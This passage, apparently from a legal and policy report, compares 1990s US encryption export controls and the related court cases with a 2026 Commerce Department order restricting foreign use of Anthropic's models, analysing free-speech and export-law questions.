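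Gore also offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years, after a one-time review, if they promised to build "key recovery" into later products. Key recovery was key escrow under a new name, with companies or other private parties holding the spare keys. Each license lasted six months, and a company that made too little progress on key recovery could lose it. After two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits. In his letter of June 30, 2026, Lutnick struck a similar bargain with Anthropic.

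Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined, though it is doubtful how many supported the idea. Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, was a member, yet he wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". Decades later he recalled that some members had wanted to help and others just did not want to say no.

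The plan also needed other countries to take part, because otherwise a French or German customer could buy a product without a spare key. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the plan, and the European Commission rejected it. Prominent cryptographers, including Diffie and Blaze, warned that a key recovery system on the scale the police wanted would be insecure, expensive and beyond what the field knew how to build.

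Members of Congress introduced some bills to promote key escrow and others to loosen export controls, but none became law. The most popular was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have banned mandatory key escrow and lifted most export limits. It eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. But in 1999 the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees approved much more restrictive versions, and the bill went no further.

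### What the government gave up, and what it kept

The administration relaxed the export controls in steps. In 1997 it let banks have stronger encryption products. In September 1998 it dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports and allowed stronger encryption for insurers, health care and some online merchants. On September 16, 1999, it announced that companies could export retail encryption of any key length, and the Commerce Department issued the rules on January 14, 2000.

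Even then, a company had to submit each new product for a one-time technical review before selling it freely to private customers abroad. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and several other places remained off limits, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. Companies also had to report many exports of products with keys above 64 bits, and sales to foreign governments stayed under tighter rules. Programmers could publish source code but had to notify the government when they did. Later in 2000 the department generally ended the 30-day wait after filing for review, but only for exports to 23 friendly countries. Some notification and review duties remained after another revision in 2004.

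These duties served the second of the government's original purposes, since officials still learned what companies were selling, but officials no longer decided how strong the encryption could be. The 1999 announcement also changed the rules on deemed exports, a major issue in the June 12 order. Foreign nationals working for American firms would no longer need licenses to work on encryption.

### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

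The best argument for the controls is that they kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for most of the 1990s, and that this was all the NSA needed. Stewart Baker, the agency's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA knew criminals and terrorists could write their own encryption. It expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. It was more concerned about large companies, because their software would reach people who would never have bothered to install a separate encryption program. PGP fits this view, since several people Jarvis and Martin interviewed, including opponents of the government, remembered it as too difficult for most people to use.

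The National Research Council accepted much of the argument. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. A Commerce Department and NSA study of January 1996 found no such foreign products. The Council therefore thought the controls had played a significant part in slowing the use of encryption worldwide.

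But it was hard to say how much of the delay abroad the controls caused. Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, yet it was not widely used in the United States either, so some of the delay must have come from customers' lack of interest. The American market is an imperfect comparison, though, because the controls affected it too. Netscape offered only one version of its browser for download, with encryption weak enough to export. Americans could buy a version with much stronger encryption in a box, but most took the download because it was easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but often would not. The FBI itself told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

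This probably benefited the FBI, but it left American companies and individuals with weaker protection against thieves and spies, even though the law formally restricted only exports. Making a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions was not, so many companies sold everyone the weak one. Anthropic faced a different practical problem in June 2026, but again a rule about foreigners determined what Americans could use.

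The controls could do little about the most important foreign targets, because major powers used encryption they had developed themselves, some of it practically unbreakable. The controls probably left more of the world's everyday communications readable for some years. No published evidence shows how much useful intelligence came from this.

### What the surveys of foreign products counted

Industry's main argument was that foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, so the controls only cost Americans business. In June 1993, the Software Publishers Association published a count of 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, but the association described only 15 as mass-market software.

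Trusted Information Systems, a security company, surveyed foreign encryption products from 1993 to 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

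These figures show convincingly that the knowledge to make strong encryption had spread. They are weaker evidence that foreign products were replacing American ones, because the researchers counted products rather than customers or sales, so a freeware program counted as much as a best seller. Some of the growth in the count may also have come from better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

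The quality of the products is also uncertain. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones. But when the National Research Council's committee examined the earlier survey, Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than 10% of the 800-odd products for which it had brochures. The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found alarming examples. A British program accepted keys of a single character, and the manual for another product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". DES with a key like that gives far less than 56 bits of protection. The committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better, so foreign products may have had these weaknesses and still been as good as American ones on average.

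### What the controls cost

The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had put annual sales of specialized security products at only several hundred million dollars. The institute's estimate is therefore plausible only if weak encryption also reduced companies' sales in much larger markets, such as office software, computers and online banking systems.

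This did happen in some cases. In 1998, a committee of government advisers, which included industry representatives, cited the German company Brokat. Founded in 1994, Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Four years later it had half of the European market, and encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue. But the advisers had picked a striking example, and it doesn't show how many other sales American companies lost. The Commerce and NSA study had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. The controls clearly cost companies money, but the estimate in the tens of billions is a projection rather than a measurement.

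Another harm from the controls became clear only in 2015. To qualify for easy export in the 1990s, software also had to use short keys in the first step of a secure connection, when the two computers agree on a key for the rest of the session. For RSA, a common public-key method, the limit was 512 bits. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because an attacker can factor a large number instead of guessing every key. Programmers built this "export-grade" option into browsers and web servers, and many still had it long after the rules changed.

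In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could trick a vulnerable browser into accepting a 512-bit key. By then an attacker could crack such a key in hours and then steal passwords and other personal data. The flaw affected Android and Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May researchers described Logjam, a similar attack that used a weakness in the protocol itself to force connections down to export-grade keys.

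Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. That decision does explain where the weak code came from, but the government had stopped requiring the code fifteen years earlier, and the companies and volunteers who maintained the software could have removed it at any time. The lesson for an emergency order is mostly that design changes engineers make to satisfy a license requirement may stay in the product for years, even though a government can withdraw the requirement in a day.

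### Why the policy changed

People who took part still disagree about why the government gave way. In early 2021 Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven of the 55 participants they had approached and asked what had ended key escrow. Most thought industry mattered most. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's interagency committee on encryption, called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Microsoft led much of the lobbying through trade associations and argued that foreigners would not trust American products with a spare key in them. Baker, who had been on the other side, said nobody looked closely at whether this was true.

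The lobbying worked partly because foreign companies also sold encryption, which let American companies warn the government that they would lose sales. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that if people abroad were going to buy encryption anyway, he preferred them to buy an American product that officials had seen rather than an Israeli or Russian one that they knew nothing about.

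Others credit the courts. Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger had sued, arguing that encryption code was speech. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said that the rulings had brought key escrow "to its knees". McConnell said that the cases never came up in the policy papers his committee sent to senior officials and the president. McConnell was much better placed than George to know what those officials read, although a government can also change course because its lawyers expect to lose. A 2003 study argued that the White House withdrew because Congress would otherwise have passed the SAFE Act, but the interviewees gave that explanation little weight.

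Eleven people's memories of events a quarter of a century earlier are limited evidence, and some of the eleven had reputations to protect. Bidzos, who thought the lobbying was decisive, was one of the chief lobbyists. Jarvis and Martin were also explaining only the end of key escrow, which they date to around late 1997, whereas the government did not abandon its limits on key length until September 1999. By then the SAFE Act had majority support in the House, and the government's own advisory committee had just recommended raising the mass-market limit to 128 bits. In May 1999 a federal appeals court had also ruled for Bernstein, holding that the Commerce Department's encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Industry lobbying is the best-supported explanation for the end of key escrow, but the evidence does not separate its effect on the 1999 decision from that of Congress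 or the courts.

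## What did the courts say about encryption code, and would it protect an AI model?

Three men sued over the encryption controls: Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics; Philip Karn, an engineer; and Peter Junger, a law professor. Bernstein and Junger won important rulings, but the court that ruled for Bernstein withdrew its opinion, and the government loosened its rules before any appeals court finally decided whether they were constitutional. The common claim that the courts agreed code is speech and struck the controls down therefore overstates what the men won.

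All three relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication. Officials who grant permission can hide their real reasons for refusing it, and people who need permission may censor themselves to stay in the officials' favor.

### Bernstein: a victory that the court withdrew

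As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government controlled the export of encryption software but not of one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short string that nobody can practically turn back into the original. Snuffle showed how to build a cipher from any such function. Bernstein described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of the three. It did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued in February 1995.

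District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In August 1997 Patel found that the new rules were also unconstitutional and were aimed at a whole field of scientific research. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. About two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

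In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her ruling by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could also control a machine, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel constitutional protection. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. She also objected that officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, which she considered little better than having no standard.

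Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing that much software was "surely" not expressive and giving no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was more like a tool than speech, because most people who exported it wanted to encrypt messages rather than discuss encryption. The rules also covered hardware but not printed articles. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the government could not apply the rules to his academic work, but not that the rules were invalid as a whole. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion, but saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

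On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing never took place. After the Commerce Department loosened its rules, the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000.

Bernstein then challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino promised that the government would not enforce several of their provisions. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email officials whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises when she dismissed the case in 2003, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). The Clearinghouse says she dismissed it for lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein had not shown an injury that entitled him to sue. His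 own timeline on cr.yp.to gives the reason as ripeness, meaning that he had sued too early. Either way, Patel did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed in the back. The department said yes. A week later he asked about a computer disk containing the same code, and the department replied that the disk was a munition. He appealed twice within the department and lost both times, the second in June 1995.

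Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him. The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list, so Richey dismissed Karn's claim that the department had acted arbitrarily. The bar did not cover constitutional claims, as both sides agreed. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He treated the rule as "content-neutral" because officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications and had shown no hostility to anything the code expressed.

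That made the rule much easier to defend. Courts presume that a content-based rule is invalid, but a content-neutral one has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not restrict more speech than that interest requires.

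Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey would not consider this argument because he saw it as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy judgment, which the court "will not scrutinize". He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

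In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court in an unpublished judgment that lawyers may not cite as precedent. Control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, so the D.C. Circuit told the lower court to consider whether it could now review Karn's claim of arbitrary treatment. No appeals court ever ruled on his speech claim.

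### Junger: the ruling that survives

Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland and wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a license if it included controlled software. A district judge ruled that the First Amendment did not protect such code because it was mainly functional.

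The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Programmers communicate through source code in the same way, so the First Amendment protects it. In Martin's view, what the code does becomes relevant later, when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them.

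The evidence did not answer that question, so Martin sent the case back for the lower court to examine the amended rules. Junger settled instead because he did not want to risk his victory, according to his account in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

*Junger* is the only one of these appeals court opinions that is still binding precedent. It requires federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee to treat source code as protected speech, but it did not hold that the export controls were unlawful. Fletcher's opinion binds no court, though lawyers can still borrow its reasoning. Patel's and Richey's opinions came from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree with them. The only injunction against the controls protected a single program for about two weeks, and the Commerce Department relaxed the controls itself.

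This matters for challenges to the June 12 order. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on June 23, filed in Washington, in the court where Richey had ruled against Karn. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's opinion would have been binding had it not been withdrawn. Neither city is in the Sixth Circuit, so that circuit's ruling doesn't bind the courts in either.

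### The June 12 order and the safeguards for licensing speech

Fletcher judged the encryption rules by the standard in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland had convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Court let states keep licensing films but required three safeguards, because a censor's job is to censor and a slow appeal can suppress a film as effectively as a ban.

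| Safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may hold up speech only for a short, specified time. | Officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. | The order applied "until further notice". |
| A court must be able to review the decision promptly. | The rules barred courts from reviewing final decisions. | Lutnick offered no route to a court, and export law closes the usual one. |
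| The censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. | The judges did not decide whether this applied, because the rules failed on the other two. | The government did not go to court. Anthropic had to apply for a license under a regulation that presumes refusal. |

The June 12 order fails all three requirements if *Freedman* applies. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, well within the 90 days that the encryption rules allowed, but the time limit has to be set in advance, and on June 12 Anthropic could not know how long the order would last. The requirement that the government bear the burden of going to court is the least certain of the three. In 1990 three Supreme Court justices said that a licensing authority need not sue when the applicant has good reason to do so itself, and a company as large as Anthropic could have sued.

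The government would probably argue that *Freedman* does not apply because export controls cover machine tools and chemicals as well as software. On this view, they resemble a building permit law, which nobody can challenge as censorship just because a newspaper might want to build a printing plant. Fletcher rejected this argument for encryption because the rules had special provisions for encryption source code. The military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited has no such provisions for AI. But his letter named two products that mainly produce text, so it looks much less like a general law.

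The government gained a better argument in 2002, when the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* that a content-neutral permit system for events in a public park did not need the *Freedman* safeguards. Fletcher's view that the government's purpose was irrelevant at this stage is now harder to defend. Even under *Thomas*, officials need standards clear enough for a court to check whether they have followed them. The standard in Lutnick's regulation is "unacceptable risk", and his letter gave no facts about the risk, so a judge would have had little to check.

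The government could also try to justify a prior restraint directly. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. The government did not claim that Bernstein's code met this standard. It may have classified evidence that Fable 5 met it, but the public evidence is one piece of exploit code, which falls far short.

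### Are a model's weights speech?

Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code. Fletcher and Martin protected source code because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read weights that way, so they are closer to object code, on which Fletcher expressed no opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a program can be speech when it conveys information to a person, even if it also runs a computer. Researchers do learn from weights by examining and altering them, and a developer who publishes weights may be contributing to that research. The government could reply that people also study engines and viruses, which are not speech.

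The answer matters most for open-weight models, because a scientist who wants to post a model online for colleagues is in much the same position as Bernstein. Anthropic was not trying to publish the weights of Fable 5, so even a ruling that weights are speech would have done little to help its customers.

Bernstein's case is more useful to Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the order also covered. They exchange source code and technical ideas with American colleagues. Fletcher noted that the encryption rules restricted conversations with foreign nationals inside the United States as well as publication abroad. The government would answer, as Nelson did, that engineers at a company share code mainly to build a product. That fairly describes much of their work, but not all the research they discuss.

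### Are the answers speech, and whose?

A model's answers look more like ordinary speech than its weights do, because people read them. The Harvard Law Review observed that users of Fable 5 see only the answers. But constitutional rights belong to people and organizations, and it is unclear whose speech an answer is. Legion LegalTech separately claims that the answers fall under a statutory exemption for "informational materials".

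Anthropic could argue that Claude's answers are its own speech, because it trains Claude to answer in particular ways and to refuse some requests. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. The government would reply that nobody at Anthropic chooses the words of an answer or knows what they are. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested in *Moody* that a company that leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool might not be expressing anything itself.

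In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway considered whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court took up the question.

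Two days earlier, a Georgia state court had ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false account of someone accusing Walters of embezzlement. The judge applied the usual defamation rules, including the constitutional protection for statements about public figures, and did not need to decide whether ChatGPT's answer was OpenAI's own speech. Neither case shows how a court should treat an order that stops all output in advance, because both concern liability after someone has read the output.

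Alternatively, the speech might be the user's. A novelist or lawyer who drafts with Claude uses it to produce their own words, and the Supreme Court has been wary of restrictions on the tools of expression. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The government could point out that users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Fletcher did not think a prior restraint was justified just because speakers had other ways to make the same point, but few users could say that Fable 5 was their only way to express themselves.

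### Do users have a right to receive the answers?

Users might have a claim even if a model's answer is nobody's speech, since the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. Conway likewise let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, although she had not accepted that the output was speech. An American customer of Anthropic could make the same argument, and a paying subscriber has a closer connection to the source than a casual reader.

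The government's best reply is that the June 12 order did not forbid any American to use Fable 5. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. But if a court accepted the unnamed official's account that Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown, the government would have difficulty describing the effect on Americans as an accident.

Foreign users have a weaker claim. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, although foreigners living in the country generally do. Fletcher held that an American speaker's rights include reaching a foreign audience, so if the model's answers are Anthropic's speech, the company could object to losing its customers in Paris or Seoul. If only users have rights, most of those customers would have no First Amendment claim.

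### Did the order target content or function?

Even if a court decided that Fable 5's answers were speech, the government could win by showing that it was regulating what the model does. *Corley* would strongly support that argument. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than any information it conveyed. The government could make the same argument about Fable 5, because a model that writes and runs code for its user is operating a computer, and officials say they were worried about attacks on computers.

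*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government even more. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed the law raised a First Amendment issue but upheld it unanimously. Because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million Americans, the Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. It also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security, even though the law named one company and affected a vast amount of ordinary speech.

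The TikTok case differs in two important ways. Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and gave the owner 270 days to sell, while Lutnick's letter took effect at once and included no findings. The danger from TikTok's data collection also had nothing to do with what people said on the app, whereas some of the danger from Fable 5 came from the meaning of its answers. Its explanation of a flaw in a bank's software, for example, is dangerous because a person can read it and learn from it. A rule against such explanations is harder to call content-neutral than a rule against unlocking DVDs.

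But the government can win even when it restricts speech because of what the speech teaches. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert training to foreign terrorist groups, even in how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien* and still deferred to the government's view of the danger. That ban left people free to speak independently about the same groups and subjects. The June 12 order was much broader, covering a foreign student's request for essay help as well as a request for exploit code.

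A court would therefore probably not strike down an order like this simply because AI output is speech. The challengers' better argument is that the order restricted far more than the danger required and that the government offered no evidence for it. Their chances depend on whether the judge requires proof that the harm is real, as Martin did in Junger's case, or refuses to question the president's judgment, as Richey did in Karn's.

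## Did export control law allow the order?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds but gave little reasoning, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the government's case. It depends on four claims:

- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the EAR.
- Letting a foreign national use a hosted model is an export of that model.
- The risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models justified a license requirement for the whole world.
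- ECRA let the Commerce Department impose interim controls at once, without interagency review or public comment.

The order fails if the government is wrong about what counts as an item or an export. It could still stand if the government is wrong about only one of the other two issues, military intelligence and interim controls, because Lutnick cited them as separate grounds.

### Is a model an item under the EAR?

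The EAR covers physical goods, software and technology. It applies to such items anywhere in the United States, and to American items anywhere in the world, unless they are specifically excluded, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are files on Anthropic's servers, so the EAR very probably covers them. The military intelligence regulation applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so the weights did not have to be on the Commerce Control List.

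But Lutnick named the models, not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" ("required" in the EAR) for developing, producing or using some other item. Lutnick did not say what Anthropic's models were necessary for. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996.

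The government could avoid this problem by calling the weights software, but it would then have trouble applying export controls to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, and weights look more like object code.

In its AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS classified the weights of certain advanced closed models as technology. It put them on the control list under the number 4E091, in which the "E" stands for technology. Sources disagree about when the rule was rescinded. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while the Harvard Law Review dated the rescission to May 2025.

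On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. It left the formal repeal for a later notice, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). On June 12, the entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. The entry would not have helped Lutnick much, because it controlled copies of the weights, and Anthropic's customers never received any.

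Under § 734.7, the EAR also excludes published technology and software. The Harvard Law Review called this a plausible defense for Anthropic. But the public could only use Fable 5 as a service, and nobody outside the company could copy it. The exclusion would be much more useful to the developer of an open-weight model.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter required a license to send either model abroad or release it to a foreign person. If answering a prompt does neither, the letter, read literally, did not cover ordinary customers and applied mainly to foreign employees who worked with the weights. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by relying on that reading, and an unnamed official's account of Lutnick's call with Amodei suggests that Lutnick meant the letter to cover customers.

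For years, BIS had told cloud companies that remote use was not an export. In its first opinion on the subject, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models because it could not determine its customers' nationality.

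A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's foreign technicians who could see customers' stored controlled data. Latham & Watkins explain that the provider did not need deemed export licenses for them because it was not the exporter of its customers' data.

The third opinion is the closest to Anthropic's case. A company asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where customers used programs on the provider's servers without downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS replied that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets the processed data back has not received an export of software. Fable 5 users also send data to a server and get a result back.

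BIS based each opinion on the facts that a particular company had described, and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The cloud customers of 2009 also ran their own programs on their own data, whereas Claude writes the answers it returns. But Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on all three opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

BIS's 2016 rule on the meaning of "release" also counts against the government. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because such access reveals nothing. Someone who chats with Fable 5 learns what the model can do but sees none of its weights.

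Under another 2016 change, companies may store controlled technology on foreign servers if they encrypt it properly, but giving someone abroad the password or key counts as an export. The government could compare an Anthropic account to such a password. The comparison is weak, though, because someone with the password can read the technology, while someone with an account can only ask the model questions.

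ECRA itself gives the government some support. A policy statement in the act calls for officials to identify critical technologies and regulate their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". This suggests Congress did not want companies to escape the controls by relabeling a sale as a partnership or a service. But the statement is still about "release", so it does not settle whether a chat with a model counts as a release.

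The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff, because some of them worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

### Do distillation and dangerous answers change this?

The government would probably reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it would struggle to deny that the danger is real.

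The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering object code. The deemed export rule does not treat sharing object code as a release, even though a skilled engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backward from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release. Distillation also takes far more queries than most people ever make, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban every foreign user.

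Rozenshtein makes a more promising argument for the government, that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gives a user the information needed to develop software for cyberattacks, and the EAR covers that software, the answer might count as technology. The government would then not have to prove that Anthropic had released the model, because the user clearly received the answer. BIS left room for this argument in its 2014 opinion, where it ruled out an export of software but added that there "may be export of technology".

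This argument might justify requiring licenses for certain answers, but it would not cover a Canadian lawyer's request to summarize a contract. It would not cover some technical answers either, because the EAR excludes published information, and Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were already known. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or name any controlled item they might help someone build.

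To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Rozenshtein recognized that the blanket ban depended on this, and Anthropic and the officials disagreed about whether the filters could. Even if the government proved its case, it would be restricting many lawful exchanges to prevent a few exports, and neither ECRA nor the EAR clearly gives it that power.

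### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS much of the power Lutnick claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The House text (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*) adds "remote access" to ECRA as a category separate from exports. The category covers any foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the commerce secretary decides the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. On June 25, almost two weeks after Lutnick's letter, FDD Action was still urging Congress to close what it called a "dangerous loophole" (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

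Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said of remote access to advanced chips that BIS "has no authority to require a license". Mayer Brown draws the same conclusion from the bill's existence. This is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but it does not prove what it means. Congress sometimes passes bills to remove doubt about existing law, and only one chamber had passed this one. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips.

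The House version would probably have allowed a ban on foreign use of Fable 5. The Senate version is narrower. It covers people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use items on the Commerce Control List through cloud infrastructure, according to Sen. McCormick's office (2025). Lutnick could not have used that version against customers in Canada or France.

BIS has restricted remote use of chips without calling the use itself an export. In January 2026, it made some licenses for selling chips to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

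BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 goes further. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers sales to companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.

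The rule requires a license for shipping chips, so it does not directly cover Anthropic's customers, but its design is still informative. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a BIS press release (2026). It came five months after Lutnick treated the use of a model as an export, and although it discusses remote access at length, it did not add that idea to the regulations. It also deleted the control list entry for model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not "entirely upend" it.

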